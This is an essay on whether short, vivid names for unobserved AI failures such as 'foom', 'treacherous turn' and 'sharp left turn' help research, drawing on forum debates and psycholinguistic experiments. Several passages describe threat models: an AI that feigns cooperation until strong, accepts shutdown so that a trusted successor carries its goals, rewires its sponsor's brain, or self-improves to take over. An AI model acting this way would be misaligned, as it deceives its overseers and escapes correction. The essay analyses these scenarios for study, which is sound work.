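# The case for memorable names for AI failures nobody has yet observed

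## Names for AI failures that nobody has seen

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and also the research on that problem. Much of this research concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers who worry about them often have no accident to report and instead describe how such a system might go wrong. A hypothesized failure is one that someone describes before anyone has observed it. Several hypothesized failures have short, striking names, such as "foom", "treacherous turn" and "sharp left turn", and people in the field disagree about whether such names do more good than harm.

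Two further terms recur in that disagreement. A threat model is an explicit, step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. A handle, or "concept handle", is a short phrase that stands for a longer idea. The oldest of the names, "foom", shows the difference. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In "AI Go Foom", Hanson set out the argument he took Yudkowsky to be making. On that account, a machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets faster at it as it gets smarter. A system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, however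 far behind it starts, and if the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Those steps make up a threat model. A critic can accept that machines could rewrite their own code and still deny that the growth would keep accelerating. The name "foom" brings the whole argument to mind for people who already know the steps.

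### Four kinds of wording

Writers can refer to a hypothesized failure with four kinds of wording. A vivid name is short and draws on an image or a story, as "sharp left turn" brings to mind a vehicle suddenly leaving its course. A plain short name consists of ordinary descriptive words, such as "goal misgeneralization". Readers who haven't learned an opaque name can't guess its meaning from the words. For example, psychologists use "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking, but the same words could have been used for the slow, deliberate kind. A neutral description is a phrase or sentence that states what happens in the scenario, without an image or a coined term.

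An author may use more than one of these for the same idea. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares states his claim neutrally as "capabilities generalize further than alignment" and also calls the event he expects a "sharp left turn". Generalization here means how far what a system learned in training carries over to situations unlike its training.

The names in the table below date from 2008 to 2025. "Treacherous turn" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The passage that introduces it also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues put "goal misgeneralization" in the title of a 2022 paper. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory of misalignment in a 2023 essay. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the most recent name, "gradual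 disempowerment", in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

| Name | Who and when | What it describes | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | Hanson, 2008, summarizing Yudkowsky; coiner uncertain | An AI improves itself so fast that it passes from modest ability to overwhelming power before people can react. | Vivid, but opaque to many newcomers |
| Treacherous turn | Bostrom, 2014 | An AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough. | Vivid |
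| Sharp left turn | Soares, 2022 | An AI's abilities carry over to many new domains and its alignment does not. | Vivid |
| Goal misgeneralization | Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | An AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them in pursuit of the wrong goal. | Plain short |
| Hot mess | Sohl-Dickstein, 2023 | As AI systems become more intelligent they behave less coherently, so that their failures look like accidents more than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. | Vivid |
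| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | People lose influence over the main systems of society bit by bit, without any sudden takeover. | Plain short |

"Unobserved" here means that nobody had observed the failure when it was named, since researchers have later reported some related behaviour in AI models. Goal misgeneralization is a borderline case even under this definition, because Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in small game-playing agents in the paper that named it. Nobody had yet seen it in a system powerful enough to do serious damage.

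The origin of "foom" is less certain than those of the other entries. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, could trace the word back only to Hanson's post of November 2008 and was not sure whether Yudkowsky had coined it. If Hanson used it first, the name began as a title for a view he doubted. Yudkowsky used it in his reply to that post, where he wrote that the growth curve of a self-improving AI would be flat below a certain threshold and "FOOM" above it.

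Shortness and vividness are separate properties, though the best-known names have both. "Gradual disempowerment" has as many words as "treacherous turn" but evokes no image. Longer text can also be vivid. Before naming the treacherous turn, Bostrom tells a story several paragraphs long in which driverless trucks crash, the industry improves them, the public learns to trust them, and a research group lets a well-behaved AI out of its test environment. Most readers would find that story much more vivid than the name. By contrast, the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, defines the sharp left turn in one sentence of about thirty words that contains no image apart from the name.

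If a name helps because it is quick to say and easy to search for, a plain short name should help just as much. "Treacherous turn" can only have an advantage over a plain phrase of the same length if the image itself helps. A fair test of vividness therefore compares a vivid name with a plain short one, while a fair test of length compares a plain short name with a neutral description. Comparing "sharp left turn" with a paragraph changes both vividness and length.

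Which kind a name belongs to also depends on the reader. "Goal misgeneralization" is clear to someone who knows what generalization means in machine learning and less clear to anyone else. "Foom" varies most. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, guesses that the word imitates the sound of a substance that instantly expands to a huge volume, and a glossary on the Alignment Forum calls it "onomatopoetic vernacular for an intelligence explosion". Newcomers often hear no sound in it. LessWrong, the forum where much of this vocabulary developed, has a wiki entry titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. On its discussion page, one reader assumed the word was an acronym, asked what the letters stood for, and complained that all the participants used the term as if everyone knew it. Another reader asked the same question under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*.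 One person who answered had looked the word up and found a muffled explosion, while another thought of shaving foam, which expands rapidly but does no harm.

### Naming without a specimen

People can easily name an observed failure because they can point at it. When a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, as in Bostrom's story, investigators can examine the truck and its records, so almost any label will work. Even a mistaken label may do little harm. "Malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", which does not cause the disease, but doctors had patients to examine, so they could reject the theory and keep the word. A hypothesized failure is defined only by the words that introduce it. If two people use the same name for different scenarios, there is no observed case that would show them the mistake.

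The debate over foom ran into this problem early. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described the idea mathematically. If a fixed effort produces improvement at a constant rate, the total grows linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate. If the improvement feeds back into the effort, as when an investor uses bond interest to buy more bonds, the growth rate is proportional to the total so far, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that an AI rewriting its own methods of thought would close a whole chain of such feedback loops. He expected the process to either peter out or "go FOOM", because a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

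Commenters asked how fast a foom has to be. One objected that m can take any value, that no line divides fast growth from slow, and that the equation is meaningless without an estimate of the rate. Another argued that someone who disclaims quantitative prediction cannot also say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. This second commenter took "hard takeoff", the more sober term that Yudkowsky treated as equivalent, to mean a foom without warning, and argued that an AI that first had to become good enough to rewrite an AI textbook might give years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky replied that one can judge how narrow a gap is without predicting the exact path of whatever must pass through it. That is a fair answer on the mathematics, but it leaves open how many days or months a foom can take, and nobody has observed one that could be timed to settle the question.

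The cause of "foom" is as unsettled as its speed. Yudkowsky's original argument relied on an AI that improves itself. AISafety.info treats "foom" as roughly a synonym for "hard takeoff", which it says does not require self-improvement. It also warns that these terms have "overlapping and sometimes changing meanings".

A vivid name may also lead readers to assume things the author did not intend. "Treacherous turn" suggests a plan to betray, which fits one of Bostrom's cases, where an AI plays nice while it builds strength so that it can strike later. But he warns against reading the model too narrowly. In a second case, the AI does not mind being shut down, and may even malfunction in some reassuring way, because it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar goals and to trust that successor more. In a third, the AI has no plan at the start. Its goal is to make its sponsor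 happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Bostrom counts this as a treacherous turn too, but a reader who knew only the name would probably leave it out.

The lack of observed cases is a problem for plain names too, although they add less to it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, finds the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in a whole class of accounts, some about people losing power and others about uninterrupted progress toward a technological singularity. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself makes the more specific claim that the ordinary incentives already at work could erode human influence even without any single transformative advance in AI.

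### Why discuss failures before they occur

In *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an entry on the Arbital wiki, Yudkowsky argued against waiting to observe a failure before thinking about it. He considered predicted problems in which an AI seems to behave nicely until it reaches some threshold of cognitive ability, and then behaves less nicely. Observers would find nothing wrong below the threshold. In some of these cases the AI has not yet formed any bad intention, so even a perfect view of its thoughts would give no warning. People must therefore find such problems by reasoning in advance, or not at all. Yudkowsky added that this reasoning may well miss some of them, but he did not consider that an excuse for not trying.

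Bostrom's story adds a social side to the same argument. When his researchers test their AI, anyone who still objects faces a record of alarmists who turned out wrong and a clear trend in the data of smarter systems being safer. Large industries have a stake in going ahead, the researchers are excited about a result the field has awaited for decades, and the test results look excellent. Although each of these is a respectable reason for confidence, none is evidence about what happens above the threshold.

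Yudkowsky writes that if even one of the many proposed treacherous turns is real, then past a certain point people have to see the problem coming before it reaches them. But one real case would show only that foresight is necessary, not which of the proposed turns is real. The argument also doesn't favour any kind of wording, since a researcher can foresee a difficulty in a neutral sentence as well as in a vivid phrase. Yudkowsky's entry itself relies on a vivid phrase, "Treacherous Turn", for the central step of the argument and does not explain it.

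Yudkowsky knew of no real arguments against the practice in the literature. He expected somebody to call it too pessimistic, or to say that it was bound to lose touch with reality and produce only bad ideas even when refuted. He replied that people are demonstrably too optimistic, and that a consensus on some very obvious difficulties would oblige optimists to explain why the consensus was wrong. His entry is plainly a draft, since it contains notes to find three prestigious examples of such optimism and to pick three cases that illustrate the method, but includes none of them. Because the entry is unfinished and Yudkowsky supported the practice, it is weak evidence that no good objections existed.

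Two paragraphs at the end of the Arbital copy raise a deeper doubt. The LessWrong copy lacks them, so they are probably a reader's comment. According to this commenter, critics often object less to foresight in general than to the particular problems proposed, and they tend to say "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it". They have some reason to say this, because often nobody has modelled the problem explicitly. The commenter's example is self-referential reasoning, where an AI reasons about itself. Some researchers thought that a poor understanding of it could lead to catastrophe, but no one had clearly described a level of capability at which the trouble would begin. The commenter points out that such a description would serve both as an argument that the problem may be critical and as a way to determine exactly what the problem is.

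## The argument as its proponents state it

The most detailed arguments for coining memorable names come from writing about terminology in general. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Nonfiction Writing Advice*, tells bloggers to give their ideas catchy names. Nate Soares, who later coined "sharp left turn", defended jargon in a Twitter thread in March 2021. Duncan Sabien (2023), in *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, reprinted that thread and argued that groups think better when they coin words for new distinctions. None of the three pieces is mainly about AI failures, and each writer defends something different.

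### Catchy names for half-formed ideas

Alexander wants a concept handle to be catchy as well as short. He admires Yudkowsky's, which include "applause lights", for remarks that only invite approval, and "belief in belief", for thinking it good to believe something without actually believing it. Alexander finds these ideas interesting, but he thinks it matters more that everybody knows their short names and can talk about them easily. He doubts he will ever discover an entirely new social phenomenon. But many people have vague ideas they can't put into words, and he considers it "a big deal" to turn those into clear ideas that people can discuss. A name also helps readers remember an idea and apply it to other problems.

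His evidence is that certain names caught on among people he knows. He does not compare them with names that failed to spread, or with the same ideas under duller names. His examples also vary in style. "Applause lights" is vivid, while "belief in belief" and his own "trivial inconveniences" are plain. He uses "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, for competition that leaves everyone worse off, a meaning most newcomers could not guess. He therefore makes a case for short names without showing that an image makes them work.

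The argument also fits some subjects better than others. Readers have all given up on something because of a trivial inconvenience, so that name attaches to an experience they already have, but few have a half-formed idea of a sharp left turn. Alexander recommends starting any complicated point with concrete examples, and he opened his essay on Moloch with fourteen of them so that readers could work out what they had in common. Someone who names a hypothesized failure has to invent the examples, as Bostrom did with his driverless trucks. Readers can still work out what the invented examples have in common, but this doesn't tell them whether anything real will resemble those examples.

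Writing can also create a need for short names. In *Writing non-technical mnemonic texts requires extra concept handles*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak describes adding review questions to a guide he had written. He often had to go back and name an idea in the text, because a question could not repeat the whole idea. Any short, distinct phrase would have worked. He found the problem worse in non-technical writing, which may lack a formal vocabulary.

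### Phrases that preserve a distinction

In the thread Sabien reprinted, Soares defends jargon on grounds that have little to do with names like "sharp left turn". He says clear thinking often comes from many small changes of viewpoint. After enough of them, familiar phrases stop feeling right because they merge ideas the speaker now separates or rely on an assumption the speaker has dropped. The speaker then starts to talk a little differently.

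Soares's main example is "my model of Alice wouldn't like that", which he prefers to "I don't think Alice would like that". This wording separates Alice from the speaker's picture of her. Alice can then object that the model is wrong, which Soares considers less confrontational than telling the speaker "you are wrong". He also avoids "you're wrong" as a complete sentence and prefers "you're wrong about whether I want chocolate", since a person can be wrong about one thing and right about another.

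When critics ask Soares to use ordinary phrases instead, he takes it as a request to give up the distinctions. He suspects, but offers no test to show, that people who regularly use words that ignore a distinction will gradually lose it. He is also ambivalent about jargon, because he wants his communities to welcome newcomers and knows that useful shorthand can become a badge of membership. Bystanders may pick up an unusual way of speaking without the way of thinking behind it. That risk is greater when the failure is hypothesized, because nobody can point to an example.

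The phrases that Soares defends are precise, but they are neither vivid nor especially short. His sentence about Alice's model has seven words, the same number as the sentence it replaces, and his replacement for "you're wrong" is longer than the original. By the standard of precision, "capabilities generalize further than alignment" is better than "sharp left turn", because it names the two things that generalize differently and "sharp left turn" names neither. A reader could accept everything in Soares's thread and still prefer the neutral description.

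### Distinctions that a group can store

Sabien noticed that about a fifth of his planned essays would each introduce a named concept. He wanted to answer the complaint that he was just making up terms once and for all. His title refers to the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that the structure of a language determines, or at least influences, how its speakers perceive and categorize their experience.

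Sabien argues that people who notice a new distinction tend to coin a term for it, and that people who hear the term often learn to notice the distinction, although this can take practice as well as a definition. He imagines three people who go off separately, discover one new distinction each, and come back to teach the others. Each now has three concepts for roughly the effort of discovering one and a half, which implies that learning a concept takes about a quarter of the effort of discovering it. The figures are illustrative, but the argument depends on teaching taking much less effort than discovery. Sabien adds that people lose the distinctions they do not keep in language. He thinks a culture without words such as "whisper", "murmur", "mumble" and "mutter" would find it harder to keep paying attention to the differences.

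He supports the idea of accumulation with lessons that people learned from famine, war, politics and science and passed on in words and sayings. Those lessons came from events, but a group can pass on an untested guess just as easily, and the word does not show whether it preserves a lesson or a guess.

Sabien's longest example concerns Nonviolent Communication, a method that restricts how people express complaints. Someone using it has to replace "You betrayed me" with a description of what they saw the other person do, what they recall the person agreeing to, and how they felt. Sabien found this clumsy at first, but after four or five hours of practice over a couple of weeks, he began to sense something slightly untrue in the original sentence. According to a reply in the comments, the method rules out "betrayed" because the word contains a belief about what happened as well as a feeling,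 whereas "hurt" reports only a feeling.

This is a good example of wording changing thought, but here a longer, flatter phrase replaced a short, charged one. "Treacherous turn" contains the same kind of accusation as "You betrayed me", so Sabien's own experience is a reason to be wary of that name.

Sabien rejects the idea that people have limited room for new terms. He says that useful terms stick almost without effort and useless ones drop out, so people mainly resent terms that others force on them. To show how many he had absorbed in ten years, he gave himself five minutes to list them and ran out of time before he finished. The list includes "ketosis", "paleo diet" and "corrigibility", an alignment term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it, but no name for a particular AI failure.

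One commenter objected that Sabien had counted only the cost to a person who chooses to adopt a term. Once a community uses it, every member has to learn it or struggle to follow the conversation, and newcomers may decide that the place is full of "weirdos with their own jargon". The commenter also had the impression that communities with many coined terms are often unhealthy, perhaps because the terms put off potential critics, but admitted to having no data. Sabien agreed about the costs and said they were why he had been apologetic when introducing "sazen" and "cup-stacking skills", and much less so with "setting the zero point" and "concentration of force". Unlike "sazen", "concentration of force" gives a newcomer some idea of what it means.

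### The objection from "original seeing"

A commenter whom the others call Logan raised a different problem, that a ready-made concept makes it harder to form a distinction from one's own observations. Logan calls forming a distinction this way "original seeing". Suppose someone coins the word "doobockle" for something that happens when people are wrong about their own preferences. Logan can now easily ask whether a situation is a case of doobockle. But if Logan had never thought deeply about how people relate to their preferences, it would now be much harder to do so without taking doobockle for granted.

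Logan still thought that people should use short handles when they find them useful, and that readers bear most of the responsibility for protecting their own thinking. But Logan asked writers to introduce concepts in ways that leave readers more room for that thinking. Another commenter reported that after reading a post that divided curiosity into "open" and "active", they could not think about curiosity in any other terms for about a month. The only remedy they found was to avoid the subject until the categories faded.

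That is one person's account, but "open" and "active" are ordinary adjectives, and "doobockle" is an invented word with no image in it. If a supplied concept can get in the way under either kind of name, a less vivid name will not remove the problem, and a neutral description that draws the same distinction might cause it too. Another commenter on *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* gave a reason to think established names make it worse. Once a community has settled on a term, the commenter argued, naming anything close to it but different takes a great deal of work. People may check that the term's definition technically fits a new case and then bring in all of the term's associations. If vivid names stick better, as their supporters hope, they should also be harder to replace.

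Two replies defended ready-made concepts. The first came from a writer called Ray in the thread. He saw the value of inviting readers to look for themselves but felt that something was missing when he wrote that way. He usually forms a concept because he thinks something is going wrong and wants people to fix it. If he presents it as a tentative idea, he at least partly gives up on using the post to rally them. Ray conceded that his picture of a problem is almost never fully accurate, but he thought people could only solve coordination problems by simplifying somewhat while still a bit confused.

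The other reply, apparently by Sabien, listed several drawbacks of leaving readers to find their own concepts. Some readers are already struggling to make sense of a subject and need help more than another invitation to think. If everyone sorted dogs into their own categories, they would have trouble talking to each other about dogs. The process also takes far longer for both writer and reader, and when it fails, the reader may not know whether they have learned anything. He suggested most people would do best about fifteen percent of the way from his approach toward Logan's.

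Logan acknowledged also wanting to move people in a direction, but by getting them to look at a thing before anyone argued them into a view of it. People can look at dogs or their own curiosity this way, but not at a failure that has not happened, so the objection is harder to answer for names like "treacherous turn". The nearest substitute is to have readers work through a threat model, or write down ways an AI might fail, before they learn the established names.

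### Defences of names for AI failures in particular

Few people seem to have argued at any length for naming AI failures specifically. One of the clearer statements is a comment under *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, which lists silly names that succeeded. As the commenter remembered it, "Brexit" began as a joke based on "Grexit". "YIMBY", short for "yes in my back yard", helped a movement build a coalition and get policies enacted. "Junk bonds" probably got their name from the man who popularized them. These cases show that a silly name doesn't have to stop people from taking something seriously, but we can't tell from them how often silly names fail, because the commenter chose successes. Only "Brexit" named an event that had not yet happened, and anyone could check whether Britain had left the European Union.

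*Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "recursive self-improvement", contains a more reluctant defence. The writer expands "FOOM" as "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery", enjoys the word, and thinks it points to what people would probably see in an intelligence explosion. But the writer also thinks few people like silly terms in serious discussions, and offers "sudden capabilities increase" as a boring substitute. The substitute is also short, so the choice is almost purely about vividness, and the writer expects the vivid name to lose credibility.

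Some defenders of naming put the burden of proof on its critics. One commenter on the LessWrong post *against naming things and so on* (2017) accepted that names can do harm. People may use "akrasia", the Greek term for acting against one's better judgement, as permission to keep putting things off. But the commenter saw no argument that the harms of naming outweigh its benefits. It is reasonable to ask for one, but supporters of naming have not measured the benefits either.

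More recent work gives practical advice about naming, mostly for failures that have already occurred. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) uses "Modality Neglect" as a label for "Neglect or Misinterpretation of Modality Information During Input Interpretation", where a modality is a type of input, such as an image. The shorter label leaves out misinterpretation, although a supplement keeps the full definition. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for naming failures found in a record. They recommend plain patterns such as "Failure to [required behavior]", which people can reuse when the same failure recurs, and reject vague labels such as "confusion".

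Those instructions also contain a test for whether two incidents are the same kind of failure. They are different kinds if a safeguard against one would not catch the other. Nobody has two treacherous turns to compare, but a researcher could apply the test to imagined cases. A tool that detected hidden plans might catch Bostrom's AI that behaves well while it builds strength, but it would not catch his AI that begins with no plan. By this test, "treacherous turn" covers at least two kinds of failure, and researchers who treat it as one may think a single safeguard is enough.

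Potter (2025) argues in *Naming is framing* that misnomers such as "cybersecurity" and "artificial intelligence" obscure human agency, inflate expectations and distort accountability. Potter discusses names for whole fields, but a misleading name for a failure could plausibly have similar effects.

### The case in four claims

Put together, these arguments suggest four claims that a supporter of named AI failures could make. The three main writers support them unevenly.

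1. **A name saves words.** Alexander says this almost directly, and Matuschak gives a practical instance. Soares does not support it, since his preferred phrases are no shorter than the ones they replace.
2. **A name gives critics a common target.** None of the three writers says so. Alexander implies it when he talks about ideas that people can discuss with others. Soares implies a related point, that careful phrasing makes it easier to disagree with a particular model.
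3. **A name helps research start.** Sabien comes closest, because he says that learning a term can teach people to see a new distinction. Alexander hopes that readers will use named ideas to solve other problems. Neither shows a name leading to a research programme.
4. **A name carries warnings to busy people.** This is only implied in the three main texts. Ray's wish to rally readers and the comment about "Brexit" come closer to stating it.

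The fourth claim depends most on vividness, because a busy person may remember an image and forget a dull phrase. It also depends on what that person does next. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* considers the term "powerful AI", which may sound more exciting or more frightening to policymakers than "advanced AI". The phrase might make them more eager to reduce the risks, more eager to race ahead, or both.

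## How a short name saves words and makes an idea findable

The claim about saving words is the easiest of the four to test, because psychologists have watched short names come into use in the laboratory. They give two people a set of things that have no established names and count how many words the pair uses each time one comes up again.

### From a description to a label

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had cards showing the same twelve tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, described the cards one by one in a set order so that the other, the matcher, could put theirs in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair completed six rounds in about 25 minutes, and the experimenters shuffled the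 cards between rounds.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first and second rounds. One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", in a questioning tone, and from the fourth round on just "the ice skater".

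Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the shortening to repeated agreement. The director offers a description, and the matcher either accepts it, often with just an "okay", or asks for more. Once both have accepted a description, the director can leave some of it out in the next round. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first round and on 3% in the last. The pair therefore needed the long description first, to have something to agree on.

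Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran a similar task online with typed messages. They analysed 83 pairs, a larger sample that shows in more detail how a description becomes a label. Directors shortened a description less after the matcher had chosen the wrong figure than after a correct choice. They tended to drop whole phrases at once, and the words that survived were mostly the distinctive ones. A word was more likely to last if the director had used it for only one of the twelve figures in the first round. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use in the last round 24% to 31% of the time, depending on how the researchers broke ties. For a word picked at random, the range was 2.5% to 6.6%.

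By that standard, a name for an AI failure should rely on words that don't appear in the names of other failures. "Treacherous turn" and "sharp left turn" share the word "turn", so readers have to tell them apart by the other words.

Different pairs settled on different labels for the same figure, such as "ghost" and "angel", and the pairs' labels grew less alike from round to round. No label was obviously correct, and each pair saved words because both people kept using the same one. Many of the labels contained an image, but this is weak evidence for vivid names, because the easiest way to describe an odd shape is to say what it looks like, and both people had the shape in front of them. If "ghost" could have meant two of the figures, a wrong choice would soon have revealed the ambiguity.

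Hawkins and colleagues also warn that participants may have settled on name-like labels because tangrams are distinctive objects. For events that unfold over time, they might have settled on phrases with more verbs and prepositions. An AI failure is such an event, so a group that gradually shortened its description of one might end up with something closer to Soares's "capabilities generalize further than alignment" than to "sharp left turn".

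AI failures also tend to be named earlier in the process. In the online experiment, 57% of the words in the final labels had already appeared in the first descriptions, so the labels were mostly made of words from longer text that the matcher had understood. A writer who names an idea in the essay that introduces it chooses the name before any reader has had a chance to misunderstand the idea.

### People who were not part of the conversation

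A label that works well for one pair may mean little to anyone else. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark added a third person to the tangram task. This overhearer listened to the director and matcher and tried to arrange the same figures, but could not speak to them. Overhearers placed the figures less accurately than matchers did.

The likely reason is common ground, the things each partner knows that the other knows. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), two people understand each other efficiently when their beliefs about their common ground are coordinated, and collaborating helps them coordinate those beliefs. The director stops explaining once the matcher has understood, and an overhearer who is still puzzled can't ask for more. The director who ended with "the ice skater" had mentioned the figure's two arms in each of the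 first three rounds. Anyone who joined in the fourth would have heard only the label.

*From partners to populations* (2021) also describes a version of the experiment in which a new listener, who has heard none of the earlier rounds, takes over after six rounds. Hawkins and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that a pair's labels do not carry over to a new listener.

Most readers of a forum post are in the overhearer's position. They can comment only after the author has finished the post, and many never do. Speakers seem to adjust when they notice they are in a similar situation. According to Galati and Brennan (2010), people shorten repeated references substantially less when they talk to a silent listener, an imaginary one or a tape recorder. Someone who writes "sharp left turn" without explaining it is treating all readers as partners from earlier rounds. This is reasonable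 on a forum where most readers have followed the discussion for years, but much less so in an article for the public.

### Whether labels speed up learning

Names might also help people learn an idea, which would be a larger benefit than saving words. The best-known experiment on this is Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland's *Language Is Not Just for Talking* (2007). Participants imagined that they were explorers on another planet and had to decide which aliens to approach and which to avoid. The sixteen aliens were of two kinds, which differed slightly in the shape of their heads and bases. After each choice, participants heard a buzz or a bell indicating whether they were right. Some then also saw or heard a nonsense name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious".

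The names were redundant because the buzz or bell had already given the answer, but participants who got them still learned the two categories faster than participants who got none. To check whether any extra cue would have the same effect, the second experiment included a group who saw each alien move up or down to show which side of the planet it lived on. This cue did not help in the way the names did.

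Kaicher (2025) repeated the second experiment online in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, with 76 adults in four groups of 19 and nine blocks of sixteen trials. Unlike in the original, the groups with names did not improve faster than the others. People who heard the names scored about 8.5 percentage points higher than people who read them, but neither group differed reliably from the people who got no names. Kaicher called this a partial replication because the original study had also found some overall difference between the groups. In *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, however, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) wrote that they had failed to replicate the key result.

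The failure is not conclusive. Kaicher's participants were aged 22 to 78, whereas the original participants were students, and Kaicher's did worse on the task overall. The main statistical model also treats each participant's nine scores as if they came from nine different people, so differences between individuals add noise to the comparison of learning rates and make a real benefit harder to detect. Even so, the effect can't be very robust if it disappears when people do the same task at home.

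Suppose the original result is right. Its participants saw 144 aliens, counting repeats, and after each one they learned whether they had sorted it correctly. The names may have helped them notice what the members of a category had in common. Nobody can practise this way on treacherous turns, since there are no real ones to sort or to check answers against. A teacher could write sixteen fictional cases and mark the answers, but students would be learning the teacher's idea of the category.

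The names in the experiment, such as "leebish", also bring no picture to mind, so any benefit came from having a name at all. The result therefore does not support vivid names over plain ones.

### Short codes for frequent messages

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Entropy, and Short Codes" discusses which ideas should have short names. Its argument comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages efficiently. A good code uses the shortest signals for the most common messages and longer signals for rare ones. Yudkowsky applies the same rule to words and concludes that the choice of a word for a concept is less arbitrary than it looks.

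A small example shows the gain. Suppose a group discusses only four topics. Half its messages are about topic A, a quarter about B, and an eighth each about C and D. If every topic has a code of two binary digits, each message takes two digits. The group can do better with 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The average length is then

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 digits.

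In the ideal code, a message with probability p is −log₂ p digits long, and the average length is called the entropy. Giving a short code to the wrong topic raises the average. If A and C swap codes, it rises to 2.5 digits, which is longer than if all four topics had codes of equal length.

The probability in this formula is the share of messages about a topic, not the chance that the thing described will happen. A group may have good reason to mention the treacherous turn every day, and so to give it a short name, even if no AI ever makes one. The short-code argument therefore supports short names for hypothesized failures that people discuss often, but it gives no reason to think those failures are likely.

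The comparison with codes is also loose in one respect. Short binary codes are scarce, so giving one to A leaves fewer for the other topics. English has an enormous number of unused three-word combinations, so calling an AI failure a "sharp left turn" does not force any other failure to have a longer name. A group's members can become less willing to learn new terms, although Sabien denies that this is much of a limit.

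A more serious difficulty is that someone who names an AI failure before anyone has seen it has to guess which parts of the idea will turn out to be essential. People have used "foom" since 2008 and still disagree about whether self-improvement is part of its meaning. In *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, Gwern agrees that mathematical notation is useful because it gives short sequences of symbols to common operations, but adds that this works because the notation contains knowledge people had already gained. Notations tend to start clumsy and improve as researchers learn what matters. Maxwell first published his theory of electromagnetism as twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others slowly reduced to the four that physicists use now.

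### When a name repays the effort of learning it

Suppose a neutral description of a failure takes 35 words, a little more than the Alignment Forum's definition of the sharp left turn, and a name takes 3. Each use of the name saves 32 words, but a reader must first read 400 words to learn what it means. These figures are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that all words are equally hard to read.

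If D is the length of the description, N the length of the name and L the extra reading needed to learn it, then n uses cost a reader nD words with the description and L + nN words with the name. The name comes out ahead when

n > L / (D − N).

With the figures above, the break-even point is 400 / 32 = 12.5 uses. After twelve uses, the reader has read 436 words with the name, compared with 420 with the description. After thirteen, the total is lower with the name, at 439 words compared with 455. A reader who meets the name only once reads 403 words instead of 35.

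The result depends heavily on L. The table changes that number and keeps the other two fixed.

| Extra reading to learn the name | The name saves words from |
|---|---|
| 35 words | the 2nd use |
| 100 words | the 4th use |
| 400 words | the 13th use |
| 2,000 words | the 63rd use |

The top row is for a name that readers can learn from the description alone. Many names are probably close to this for casual purposes, but a researcher who wants to argue about the idea would need to read more. L should include only the extra reading that the name requires. If a reader needs the same 400 words of background to understand the description, they have to read those words with or without the name, so the name saves 32 words from the first use.

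A writer who knows the name saves 32 words with each use, but readers who don't know it have to learn it. Suppose a writer uses the name once, and every reader who doesn't know it stops to read the 400 words that explain it. If q is the share of readers who don't know the name, the average reader reads 3 + 400q words. This is less than the 35 words needed without the name only when q is below 8%. By this calculation, an unexplained name suits a post for specialists, nearly all of whom will know it, but not a text in which one reader in ten is new to the subject.

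The formula does not include vividness, so a plain three-word name would save as much as a vivid one of the same length if both took equally long to learn. A plain name may take less learning, because readers can guess part of its meaning, and an opaque name probably takes more. A vivid name could still save more if its image kept readers from forgetting it, since a reader who forgets a name has to learn it again. None of the experiments above compared vivid names with plain ones, so they can't show how often this happens.

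### Search, links and tags

On a forum, a fixed name also helps people find what others have written. Suppose three authors describe the same scenario. One writes of an AI that behaves well until it is strong, another of cooperation that ends when the system no longer needs people, and the third of a model that passes every test before it seizes control. These descriptions share hardly any important words, so a search for the wording of one would miss the other two. If all three also use "treacherous turn", a search for that name finds them all.

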